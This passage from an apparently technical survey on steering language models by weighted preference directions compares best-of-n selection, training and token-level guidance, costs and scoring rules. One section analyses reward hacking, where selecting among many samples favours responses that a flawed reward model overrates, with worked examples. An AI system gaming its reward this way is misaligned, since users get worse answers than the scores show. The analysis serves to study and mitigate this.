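| Best of 128, before training | 0.238 | 0.341 |
| One response, after training | 0.322 | 0.317 |

The gap in side effects between easier and harder requests narrowed after training, mainly because side effects grew on the easier requests while barely changing on the harder ones. Chang and colleagues nevertheless see the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the two attributes more independently. Asking for a helpful but short answer also goes against the usual correlation, and neither method made much difference to side effects in such cases.

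### Does the result apply to preference directions?

Chang and colleagues selected the response nearest to a target point, not the one with the highest projected score. The two rules agree when the target is very far away. Suppose the target lies at distance t from the original text in direction v. The squared distance from a response with scores r to the target is

‖r − z₀‖² − 2t · v · (r − z₀) + t².

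The last term is the same for every response. As t grows, the middle term outweighs the first, so the nearest response is the one with the highest projected score. When the target is close, the first term also matters, and it penalises changes the user did not ask for.

In the example above, the target was (0.8, 0.4) and one rewrite scored (0.7, 0.6). Suppose a second rewrite scores (0.65, 0.42). The rule in the study picks the second because it is nearer to the target, at a distance of 0.15 instead of 0.22. However, the projected score along the requested direction, (1, 0), ignores the first rewrite's extra formality and is higher for that rewrite, at 0.7 against 0.65.

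The low orthogonality of best-of-128 therefore probably doesn't carry over to selection by projected score, which would have allowed more side effects. The effect of doubling n doesn't carry over either, because a sample near a point has to be right on several attributes at once, while a sample can get a high projected score from a large gain on one.

The broader finding seems more likely to hold because, under either rule, training makes the wanted responses more common, which selection can't do. How much better training would do along a preference direction is unknown, especially with a learned reward model in place of exact formulas.

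### How many prompts make training worthwhile?

Wang and colleagues put the training cost of each DPA round at about 60 GPU-hours, so four rounds cost 240 GPU-hours, or 864,000 GPU-seconds. Best-of-5 needs four more generations per prompt than a single response. At the 16.8 seconds per generation that Mao and colleagues' timing implies, those four take 67.2 seconds. The costs are equal after

864,000 / 67.2 ≈ 13,000 prompts.

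This number is small for a public chatbot but large for a single user. The estimate is rough, and the true figure could be far higher.

Wang and colleagues trained on A6000 GPUs, which are slower than the A100-class GPU used for the 16.8-second figure. Training would take less time on an A100, which lowers the break-even point. Batching raises it by much more, because the 16.8 seconds apply to responses generated one after another, and a server that generates many at once needs far less GPU time for each.

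The 60 GPU-hours probably also leave out the sampling, if Wang and colleagues used every prompt. Half of UltraFeedback is about 32,000 prompts, so 80 responses to each would make 2.56 million responses per round. To write them all in 60 GPU-hours, each GPU would have to finish about 12 responses per second, with no time left for fine-tuning.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming 10.24 million sampled responses over the four rounds and an invented figure of 0.2 GPU-seconds per response with batching.

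| Assumption | Training cost (GPU-seconds) | Extra cost of best-of-5 per prompt | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling cost, answers one at a time | 0.86 million | 67.2 seconds | 13,000 prompts |
| Batched sampling, answers one at a time | 2.9 million | 67.2 seconds | 43,000 prompts |
| Batched sampling and batched answers | 2.9 million | 0.8 seconds | 3.6 million prompts |

The last row is the fairest comparison for a large service, which would also batch its answers. The invented speed has only a limited effect on that row. If a response takes the same compute in training and in use, the sampling in training alone takes as much compute as the extra generations of best-of-5 for 2.56 million prompts, whatever the speed.

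Chang and colleagues' training run was much smaller. One pass over 3,072 requests, with 64 rewrites each, produces about 197,000 generations. Best-of-128 needs 127 extra generations per prompt, so it exceeds that total after about 1,550 prompts. Best-of-5 exceeds it after about 49,000 prompts. These counts leave out the compute used to update the model.

The break-even point would settle the choice only if best-of-5 from an untrained model were also as good as one response from the trained model, and nobody has tested this for DPA. The count toward break-even starts again whenever the developer changes the attributes or retrains the reward model. Both methods need a reward model, so the compute it uses doesn't affect the comparison.

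### Guiding each token

A middle course leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts its choice of each token. A second, usually smaller model predicts how each possible next token would affect the final scores. The program then multiplies the probability of each token by

exp(β · (λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₖVₖ)),

where Vᵢ is the predicted score on attribute i, λᵢ is the user's weight for it and β sets the strength of the guidance. Finally, it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

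Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%. Their weighted predictions are 1.0 and 1.5, and β is 2. The products are 0.7 × e² = 5.2 and 0.3 × e³ = 6.0, so after rescaling, the probabilities are 46% and 54%. The second token is now more likely because the program predicts that it will lead to a better response.

In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 1.1-billion-parameter value model for each attribute. For training data, they continued partial responses several ways and averaged the final scores. They then repeated the process with responses generated under guidance, so that the training data also included good responses that the original model rarely produces. For speed, MAVIS evaluates only the most likely tokens at each step.

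*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single guiding model that takes the user's weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights and minimises the weighted sum of the attributes' losses. One guiding model is faster to run than several, but adding an attribute requires retraining it, whereas MAVIS needs only one more value model. Both methods use non-negative weights that add up to one, so they can't favour brevity by giving length a negative weight, and brevity would have to be a separate attribute.

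One of PARM's measures, the mean inner product, is the average projected score, except that the weights add up to one instead of having length one. In a test of helpfulness against harmlessness with a 7B model, PARM scored 2.59 on this measure, the rewarded soups method scored 1.40, and GenARM, an earlier method with one guiding model per attribute, scored 0.80. A 7B guiding model also worked with a 65B language model, which Lin and colleagues did not have to train. In that test, PARM scored 3.46 and GenARM 1.81.

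MAVIS did better than rewarded soups and matched or beat models that were each trained by reinforcement learning for one fixed set of attribute weights. This advantage is partly due to the rule for stopping training. Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS scored higher than the other methods on the test prompts, without moving much further from the original model. MAVIS also took more GPU time to train. With a 13B language model and two attributes, it took 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with just under 17 for reinforcement learning.

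Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with MOODPO, which, like DPA, trains a single model that takes the user's weights in its prompt. MOODPO sometimes matched or exceeded the best trade-offs of MAVIS but responded much less to changes in the weights. They conclude that putting weights in the prompt is a poor way to serve diverse preferences. However, when both attributes had equal weight, a language model judge preferred MAVIS to MOODPO in only 35.5% of comparisons with the 7B model, and in 62% with the 13B model. The test used only 100 prompts and did not include DPA.

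Neither group included best-of-n in its main experiments. Carleton and colleagues argue that best-of-n needs far too many samples to move a model as far as guidance can, unless the model is already fine-tuned. With the 7B model, MAVIS had a KL divergence of 18.6 when it optimised helpfulness alone. By the bound given earlier, best-of-n would need at least 340 million samples to move as far. For humour, the divergence was 3.8, which takes about 120 samples. Equal divergence doesn't imply equal reward, so best-of-n might reach the same scores with fewer samples. Still, selection looks practical only for the smaller shift.

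One drawback of guidance is that the program has to run the guiding model at every token. With a 1.1B guiding model and a 7B language model, PARM took 39 seconds to write 512 tokens on an A40 GPU. The program also needs the language model's token probabilities, and the value models in MAVIS must split text into tokens the same way the language model does.

### When to use each, and why to combine them

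Selection suits cases where there are few prompts, the model is available only through a text interface, or the attributes or reward model still change often. It is also the quickest way to find out whether a direction gives people what they want before paying for training. Training suits a service that answers millions of prompts along the same few attributes, particularly if its model rarely writes the kind of response people want. Guidance is an option for operators who can read a model's token probabilities but can't afford to retrain it.

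An operator can also train a model and then select among its responses. Suppose one perfect round of DPA gives single responses the distribution F(t)¹⁶. The best of five responses from the trained model then has the distribution F(t)⁸⁰, the same as the best of 80 from the untrained model, but requires only five generations.

Best-of-5 selection adds less after training than it does alone, because the trained model's responses are more alike. In the normal model, best-of-5 from an untrained model gains 1.16 standard deviations. Training on the best of 16 gains 1.77, and best-of-5 from the trained model adds another 0.66, for a total of about 2.43.

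Selection is more useful when the trained model follows its prompt only loosely. If a model writes nearly the same answers at −15° and −30°, a program can still rank its samples by the exact weights the user chose. Neighbourhood sampling on the DPA model combines the two methods in this way.

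## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

The calculations so far have assumed that the reward model's scores are correct. When scores contain errors, picking the highest one favours responses whose scores are too high. The true gain is then usually smaller than the measured one. In worse cases, drawing more samples lowers the quality of the selected responses.

### Why the winning score is too high

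The winning response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it. Suppose the true projected scores of a model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100) = 14.1 points, so the highest of five is on average 1.16 × 14.1 = 16.4 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that lead is error and the true gain is 8.2 points. With an error-free reward model, the average gain from five samples would be 11.6 points.

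The reward model's errors in this example average zero over all responses, but a response with a large positive error is more likely to win, so the winners' scores are biased upward.

The share of the measured gain that is real is called the reliability:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

In this model, about half of the measured gain is real, regardless of n. With 128 samples, the measured gain is about 37 points and the true gain about 18. The rest is due to errors in the reward model, but drawing more samples still increases the true gain.

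### Some directions are less reliable than others

Reliability can differ between users of the same reward model. In this invented example, true helpfulness and verbosity again each have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.6. The reward model now adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 to each score.

A preference direction has length one, so the error in the projected score has a variance of 36 in every direction. The variance of the true projected score still ranges from 160 at 45° to 40 at −45°, as calculated earlier.

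| Direction | True variance | Reliability | Measured gain, n = 5 | True gain, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 160 | 82% | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| 0° | 100 | 74% | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| −15° | 70 | 66% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| −45° | 40 | 53% | 10.1 | 5.3 |

Reward model scores are therefore least reliable for trade-offs that go against the usual correlation. A user who wants helpful but short answers has less to gain from selection, and also loses almost half of the measured gain to reward model error.

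Correlated errors can change this pattern. One network produces both scores, so a response that gets the wrong helpfulness score may also get the wrong verbosity score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, as the true scores do, both cancel to the same degree along −45°, and reliability is 74% in every direction. At an error correlation of 0.8, the order reverses, and reliability is 71% at 45° and 85% at −45°. At −0.5, the original gap widens, to 90% at 45° and 43% at −45°.

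Errors can also depend on the true attributes. Suppose the errors are independent again, but the reward model adds 0.3 points to the helpfulness score for every extra point of true verbosity. The true gain at −45° then falls from 5.3 to 4.8 points, because the added helpfulness offsets part of the penalty on verbosity. To find out which case applies, an operator needs human ratings of each attribute for the same responses, because the scores alone don't show how much of their variation is error.

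### When more samples make the answer worse

With normal scores and independent errors, the gain in true score shrinks but never reverses. It reverses when a few responses have very large errors. Suppose 99% of a model's responses have true scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% have a true score of 0, but a flaw in the reward model gives them 100. Best-of-n then selects one of these flawed responses whenever the pool contains any.

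| n | Average measured score of the winner | Average true score | True win rate against one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 79% |
| 8 | 67.0 | 59.3 | 82% |
| 16 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 80% |
| 128 | 93.4 | 21.0 | 27% |

The measured score keeps rising as the number of samples increases, but the true score peaks at eight samples and then falls sharply. This is reward hacking, and it can't be detected from the measured score alone.

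The average squared error here is 100 (1% of 100²), the same as in the first example, where the errors had a standard deviation of 10. So a developer who knows only this average can't tell whether a large n will waste samples or do harm. That depends on how the errors are distributed among the highest-scoring responses.

### Coverage and the best choice of n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how well any selection method can do in the worst case with an imperfect reward model. It compares a method with a hypothetical better model, the comparator, and defines regret as the comparator's average true score minus the method's. In this analysis, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses.

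The effect of errors in the reward model depends on coverage, which is how often the language model writes the responses that the comparator would give. Let π(y|x) and π*(y|x) be the probabilities that the model and the comparator, respectively, write response y to prompt x. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over the comparator's responses, so a lower C means better coverage. If 5% of the model's responses are good and the comparator returns only those, in the same relative proportions as the model, then every ratio is 20 and C is 20.

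No method can guarantee a regret below about ¼·√C·ε. With C = 20, scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.056. More computation can't lower it, because the reward model lacks the necessary information.

For best-of-n, the result depends on the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the model's, as well as the average ratio. Suppose the comparator gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the model gives them 49.5% and 0.01% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 100. The average over the comparator's answers is about 3, but the largest ratio, C∞, is 100.

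Huang and colleagues prove that if C∞ is small, best-of-n comes close to the limit when n is about C∞·log(R/ε), where R is the maximum score. In the example where every ratio is 20, that is about 60 samples, up to a constant factor. If only the average ratio is small, even the best n can leave a regret proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, that is a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

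A large n is dangerous because selection can make a badly overrated response up to n times as likely. The mean squared error among selected responses can therefore be up to n times ε², which gives a possible loss of √n·ε. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about this much, even though coverage is good. They don't prove that every reward model has such cases. The loss also can't exceed the range of the scores.

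### A pessimistic way to select

In best-of-n, the number n controls both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the highest score. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a second setting, β, which determines how cautious the selection is.

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the n responses is one.
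3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), so that anything below the threshold gets zero.
4. Go through a batch of n responses and accept each with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), or zero if it is below the threshold. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the program accepts none, return one more ordinary sample.

The five candidates from the first section, A to E, had projected scores of 46.9, 49.5, 47.9, 47.3 and 36.6 for the user at −15°. With β = 2, the threshold is 45.4 and the weights are 0.75, 2.05, 1.25, 0.95 and 0. If the program sampled in proportion to these weights, it would return B, the highest scorer, 41% of the time, C 25%, D 19%, A 15% and E never. With β = 0.2 it would always return B, as best-of-n does, and with β = 20 it would return even E 11% of the time.

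The method needs many draws because the acceptance step rejects most of them. The highest possible projected score at −15° is 96.6, so the program accepts B with a probability of only 4.1/51.2, or 8%. On average it accepts about one draw in 26, so with only five candidates it would usually accept none.

The parameter β, not n, limits how much more likely selection can make a response. With the right β, the regret is within a constant factor of √C·ε, and increasing n can't raise it above that bound. But the right β depends on C and ε, which the user doesn't know.

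Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and university multiple-choice questions. They drew about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to one ordinary response. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
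|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama, 3B | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made the answers worse than taking a single sample, and the pessimistic method prevented this. With the strongest, best-of-n did better even at this extreme n. The reward model mattered far more than the selection rule.

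The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the table uses the best β for that method but not the best n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that the two perform similarly when n is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks, in which an answer is either right or wrong. On such tasks, the best comparator returns the model's correct answers in their usual proportions, so all its ratios are equal and C∞ is no larger than C. Most uses of a preference direction involve longer answers with degrees of quality, which could give a different result.

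### Does best-of-n look better by win rate?

A year later, one of the same researchers judged best-of-n more favourably. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate against an ordinary response instead of by average true score. They argue that a numerical "true score" may have little meaning, because people usually judge open-ended answers in pairs and developers usually train reward models on such pairs.

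They also measure the reward model's error differently, using pairwise error. This is the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with a pair counted as half an error when only one of the two rankings has a tie. The two examples above had the same squared error, but the pairwise error is 25% for the normal errors and 2% for the rare worthless responses. A large n still ruins the second reward model's results by either measure of success, so a high score on a pairwise test doesn't make a large n safe.

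To measure coverage, they count only the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the model's own. In the example with ratios of 2 and 100, the excess at M = 10 is 0.01 − 10 × 0.0001 = 0.9%. The rare answer barely affects the win rate, so a user can ignore it and draw far fewer than 100 samples.

With these definitions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases where the pessimistic method, even with the best β, has arbitrarily many times the win-rate regret of their own rule.

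The two papers don't contradict each other, because win rate and average score measure different things. Suppose a method makes nine answers in ten better by one point and the tenth worse by 50. Its win rate is 90%, but its average score falls by 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare responses with large errors, which affect an average much more than a win rate. A user who can tolerate an occasional bad answer may prefer win rate, while an operator for whom one terrible answer would do serious harm should look at the average as well.

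In both papers, too large an n leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the pessimistic algorithm. The program draws n responses, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of these at random. With n = 100 and M = 5, it picks from the top 20. The penalty for reward-model error is then at most proportional to M times the pairwise error, however large n becomes.

In the example with worthless responses, they make up 1% of the output and therefore about 5% of the top fifth. With 128 samples and M = 5, the average true score of the selected response is about 61, compared with 21 for best-of-n. For large n, this rule draws from the same distribution as the fixed-threshold rule described earlier, so a program given the right threshold would need only M draws on average.

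M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical. They expect best-of-n to remain the main method where its quality doesn't have to hold up as n grows. The guarantee also weakens if the responses are compared with another model's output, because the penalty for reward-model error grows with how much more often that model writes some response than the sampled model does. This factor could be enormous for two very different models.

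### Adapting the caution to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that no fixed level of caution suits every prompt. Their method estimates how the measured scores are distributed near the maximum and uses this to set how aggressively it selects.

Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, 1% of responses score above 0.9, while with κ = 2, 32% do. They call the second case heavy-tailed, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. In ordinary statistical usage, the term means that extreme values are more common than a normal distribution would allow.

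The program estimates κ from the highest √n scores and converts it to a number α between 1 and 2, using α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. It then picks a response at random from the pool, with a probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·score/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Here λ is a fixed setting, not the threshold in the pessimistic method, and a larger λ makes selection milder. The weight grows exponentially with the score when α is close to 1, but only linearly when α is 2. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 1.7 times as likely when α is 2.

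In this analysis, the exponential rule does better when high scores are rare, because it is more likely to return one of the few good responses. When many responses score near the maximum, there is less to gain, and the linear rule limits the damage from errors. This result depends on the power law above and takes the reward model's average error as given. The program uses only measured scores, so it can't distinguish excellent top-scoring responses from overrated ones.

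Hsu and colleagues tested three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using the same three question sets and four reward models as Huang and colleagues, with n up to 1,024. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, using another reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. In their plots of the main results, best-of-n typically rises and then falls, the pessimistic method levels off early, and Best-of-Tails avoids both problems. They report that Best-of-Tails beat all the other methods on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, but only matched the better of the two fixed strategies in some other settings.

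Hsu and colleagues say that best-of-n consistently ended in reward hacking at large n. Huang and colleagues used much the same models and a larger n, but found settings where its accuracy kept rising. The pessimistic baseline may also have been weaker than the original. At α = 2, the published weight is 1 + score/λ, with no threshold, so even the worst candidate has some chance of being selected. If Hsu and colleagues ran the baseline in this form, that could explain part of its early levelling off.

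The method is poorly suited to small pools of samples. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below 50 samples, and with five candidates it would depend on the top two or three scores.

### Choosing n for a preference direction

All three papers study a single score per response. Once a user fixes a direction, projection also gives each response a single score, so the results apply unchanged to single-direction sampling. Neighbourhood sampling needs a small adjustment. The chance that a given response wins is at most the sum of its chances of being generated under the k prompts, which is k times its average chance. The √n·ε bound therefore holds with k in place of n, if ε is the error averaged over the responses to all k prompts.

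The safe n may depend on the direction, because a flaw in the reward model can affect only some users. Suppose F, a one-line reply, joins the five candidates from the first section. Its true helpfulness is 5, but the reward model gives it 45 for helpfulness and, correctly, 0 for verbosity. At 0°, F scores 45 and loses to A's 70. At −15°, it scores 43.5 and loses to B's 49.5. At −37°, it scores 36 and beats C's 32, although its true projected score is only 4. If the model occasionally writes such replies, the user at −37° will receive more of them as n grows, while the other two users are unaffected.

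To find the safe n for a preference direction, an operator would need to select responses along it at several values of n and have people compare them with ordinary responses, judging by the trade-off that direction represents. The safe n is the point at which these judgments stop improving. The operator would need to repeat this for each direction that matters, because they can't find the safe n for one direction by testing another, or by testing the reward model's accuracy on each attribute separately.

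Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward model is well calibrated across the whole preference space, including directions outside the training range. The reward model doesn't take a direction as input, so they are in effect assuming that its attribute scores stay accurate in every weighted combination, even for the unusual responses that unusual directions produce.

Their experiments provide little evidence on this question. Both methods selected with the same reward model, so an error that affected both equally would not show up in the win rate between them. With five candidates, selection can multiply the frequency of an overrated response by at most five, which limits the harm. Mao and colleagues claim in a corollary that the advantage grows with k, but increasing k also raises that limit. More neighbours can also include more unusual responses, on which the reward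 model may be least accurate.

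## Which preferences can a single direction not express?

Ranking responses along a direction limits what a user can ask for, even when the scores are perfectly accurate. In the five-candidate example, candidate D, with scores of (65, 60), is on the Pareto front, but no preference direction selects it. D is the best choice for a user who wants the most helpful answer with a verbosity of 60 or less.

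### Why D never wins

The direction for a user who wants more helpfulness and less verbosity is (a, −b), with a and b positive. To be selected, D must score higher along this direction than both A (70, 80) and B (62, 40).

- D beats A if 65a − 60b > 70a − 80b, which simplifies to 20b > 5a.
- D beats B if 65a − 60b > 62a − 40b, which simplifies to 3a > 20b.

Together these require 3a > 5a, which is impossible when a is positive. Any penalty on verbosity large enough to rule out A also makes B better than D.

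On a plot of the scores, the straight line from A to B passes through (65, 55). D is as helpful as that point but 5 points more verbose, so it lies on the inner side of the line. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the general rule that weighted sums find only the parts of a Pareto front that bulge outwards, or only its two ends if the whole front curves inwards.

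Small pools contain few such candidates. If the two attributes are independent and normally distributed, a pool of five has an average of 2.28 candidates on its Pareto front, and 2.03 of them win for some direction. The difference of 0.25 is the average number of candidates like D, so at most about one pool in four contains one. In a pool of 16, the averages are 3.38 and 2.57, so the number of such candidates grows with n.

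### Would a coin toss do better?

One could defend weighted sums by arguing that D is unnecessary, because choosing A or B by a fair coin toss gives average scores of (66, 60), which match D's score for brevity and beat its score for helpfulness by one point.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this idea in *Panacea*, which trains one model to follow any set of non-negative weights. They show that weighted sums recover the model's entire Pareto front if the model can maximize the weighted sum for every set of weights and can represent any probability distribution over responses. The proof has four steps.

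1. Take any two models. A third model that answers like the first with probability p and like the second otherwise is also allowed.
2. The third model's expected scores lie on the straight line between the other two models' scores. The set of achievable expected scores is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every line between two of its points.
3. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a flat surface through it with the whole set on one side. The direction at right angles to that surface gives weights for which this point has the highest weighted sum.
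4. For a point on the Pareto front, none of these weights is negative, so some user preference selects it.

The training objective also includes a KL divergence penalty, and the proof treats the mixture's penalty as the average of the two models' penalties. The true penalty is never larger than this average, so the conclusion still holds for reward-based training. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar result for problems with an equivalent strongly convex form, including training with a KL penalty.

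The theorem is about averages over a model's output, while best-of-n returns one response from one pool. The coin toss has an average verbosity of 60, but each user gets an answer with a verbosity of 80 or 40. Someone who reads hundreds of answers and cares only about total help and total reading time should prefer the coin toss to D. If every answer has to fit a fixed space, the user should prefer D, because half of the coin-toss answers would be too long.

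A direction doesn't specify the coin toss either. A and B have equal projected scores only at about −11.3°, and even there the user would have to state the odds separately.

### The choice of units

Rescaling one attribute can change which response a direction selects. Halving every verbosity score in the example changes the winner at −15° from B to A, with projected scores of 54.7 for B and 57.3 for A. Halving the scores has the same effect as halving the verbosity weight, which turns −15° into about −8°. To keep the original trade-off, the user would have to choose about −28°.

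Standardising the scores removes the original units but adds an assumption about what matters. One option is to divide each score by its standard deviation in the pool, which is 7.1 points for helpfulness and 20.1 for verbosity. At −15°, the user then accepts 10.5 extra points of verbosity, instead of 3.7, for one more point of helpfulness, and still gets A. This assumes that typical differences in the two attributes matter in the same proportion on every prompt. If all the answers to a factual question are almost equally long, a two-point difference in verbosity could count as much as a 20-point difference does here.

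Calculating standard deviations over many prompts avoids that problem. But this approach still depends on the assumption that the spread of a model's output is related to what users value, and the meaning of a direction changes whenever the model changes.

Another option is to rescale each attribute so that the lowest score in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result then depends on candidates that nobody would choose. At −35°, B wins with all five candidates in the pool, but removing E, the least helpful candidate, shrinks the range of helpfulness from 20 points to 15, and A wins.

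A scale with a fixed meaning, such as word count, is easier to defend because a user can judge whether an answer justifies 100 extra words. Helpfulness has no comparable unit, so users may find it easier to choose between sample responses than to give a number.

### A minimum level of safety

Some users want enough of an attribute rather than as much as possible. Suppose three candidates have helpfulness and safety scores of (90, 40) for X, (55, 85) for Y and (50, 95) for Z. An operator who requires a safety score of at least 80 and otherwise wants the most helpful answer should choose Y.

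No single direction ranks Y above both X and Z. With weights a for helpfulness and b for safety, Y beats X only if b is more than 0.78a, and beats Z only if b is less than 0.5a. A safety weight large enough to exclude X makes Z win, because a weighted sum keeps increasing with safety even after an answer is safe enough. Choosing randomly between X and Z is a poor solution, because returning X one time in eight and Z otherwise matches Y's average helpfulness and has a higher average safety score (88), but makes one answer in eight unsafe.

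A simple remedy is to discard every candidate below the minimum and return the most helpful of the rest. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes a related approach called "satisficing alignment", after Herbert Simon's theory that people often look for options that are good enough. It criticises weighted sums because the right weights are hard to find and because such sums assume that people want to maximise every attribute.

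As evidence that a minimum score can be enough, the paper reports a test in which a reward model scored the harmlessness of Zephyr-7B-Beta's responses on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The paper therefore suggests −12 as a possible threshold, although almost one in ten of the responses that meet it could still be harmful. It recommends using GPT-4's judgments to set thresholds and human feedback, where available, to refine them.

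The paper's own method, SITAlign, adjusts token probabilities during generation instead of filtering finished responses. Like MAVIS, it uses a weighted sum of predicted scores, but it calculates the weights itself at each token. An attribute that already meets its minimum gets a weight of zero. In a test on helpfulness with a minimum for harmlessness, GPT-4 judged the responses, and SITAlign's win-or-tie rate was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier weighted method.

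SITAlign's minimums apply to expected scores, so a single response can still fall below them. Filtering a pool checks each response, but only as accurately as the reward model scores it. If safety scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, a response with a true safety of 70 passes a minimum of 80 about 5% of the time. If it passes and is the most helpful response left, the rule returns it. An operator should therefore set the minimum somewhat higher than the level they need, and decide what to do when no candidate passes.

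### A right amount of length

A direction can express a preference for more verbosity or less, but many people want a certain amount. Mao and colleagues' human raters, for example, judged whether the length was appropriate. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the user set a target value for each attribute and return the response whose scores are nearest to those targets, as Chang and colleagues did for rewritten texts.

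With a target of (70, 50), D is the nearest of the five candidates, at a distance of 11.2, and B is next at 12.8. But the rule also penalises a response that is more helpful than the target. With a target of (60, 50), B wins and A is penalised for its extra helpfulness. Setting the helpfulness target at the top of the scale avoids this. Distances also depend on units, and Adams and colleagues leave unequal attribute weights to future work.

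In their tests, the rule was more accurate when a larger Llama model produced the scores. The model scored pairs of responses to HelpSteer2 prompts on up to five attributes, and the program had to choose the response in each pair that human ratings placed nearer to the target. Accuracy was 59.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for random choice. The program can reuse the same scores for every new target.

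Another solution is to keep the direction and change the attribute. For a user who wants a verbosity of 50, the program can replace the verbosity score with its distance from 50. This distance is 30 for A and C, 10 for B and D, and 5 for E. With weights (0.8, −0.6), D then has the highest projected score, 46, followed by B at 43.6. Zhong and colleagues similarly use a conciseness score that falls as a response grows beyond a set length but doesn't rise further below it.

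The right length still varies between prompts. A fixed direction adapts to some extent, because extra detail adds more helpfulness to a tutorial than to an answer about the capital of France. But it trades helpfulness against brevity at the same rate for both, even if the user has much more time to read the tutorial.

### Choosing by the worst shortfall

The weighted Tchebycheff rule starts from an ideal point that combines the best score on each attribute. In the example, this is (70, 20), with A's helpfulness and C's verbosity. The rule returns the candidate that minimises

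max(w₁ · (70 − helpfulness), w₂ · (verbosity − 20)).

The table gives the results for weights of 8 and 1.

| Candidate | Helpfulness shortfall × 8 | Excess verbosity × 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 64 | 20 | 64 |
| C | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| D | 40 | 40 | **40** |
| E | 160 | 25 | 160 |

D wins because it is not far from the ideal on either attribute. If the verbosity weight stays at 1, C wins for helpfulness weights up to about 1.3, B from there to 5, D from 5 to 12, and A above 12. So each of the four candidates on the Pareto front wins for some weights. Chen, Lin and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this rule can reach every point on the front, whatever its shape.

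The rule needs a tie-break. A candidate at (65, 50) would tie with D at 40, although it is equally helpful and shorter.

The ideal point causes more trouble. Zhong and colleagues note that the maximum reward can be hard to determine in practice. A program can take the best values from the pool, as above, but then a losing candidate can change the winner. Suppose a sixth response has scores of (73, 100). The ideal helpfulness rises to 73, so D's worst shortfall becomes 64 and A's stays at 60. A now wins, although the new response loses with a worst shortfall of 80. A projected score never has this problem. A fixed ideal point such as (100, 0) also avoids it, but the weights then need to change. With weights of 2 and 1, D wins again.

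### Bargaining between attributes

The Nash bargaining solution comes from the theory of how parties should divide a joint gain. A selection rule can apply it by treating each attribute as a party and setting a fallback score for each. Among the candidates that improve on every fallback score, the rule selects the one with the largest product of gains. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which applies bargaining to credit assignment in training, lists scale invariance among the solution's properties. For example, halving all verbosity scores, including the fallback score, halves every product and leaves the winner unchanged.

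If the fallback combines the worst scores in the pool, (50, 80), B wins with a product of 12 × 40 = 480. C and D both have 300, while A and E have zero because each gains nothing on one attribute. A user who cares more about helpfulness can raise the two gains to different powers. With powers of 0.8 and 0.2, D beats B by 15.9 to 15.3. The rule needs no common unit, but the user must choose a fallback and, for unequal importance, the powers.

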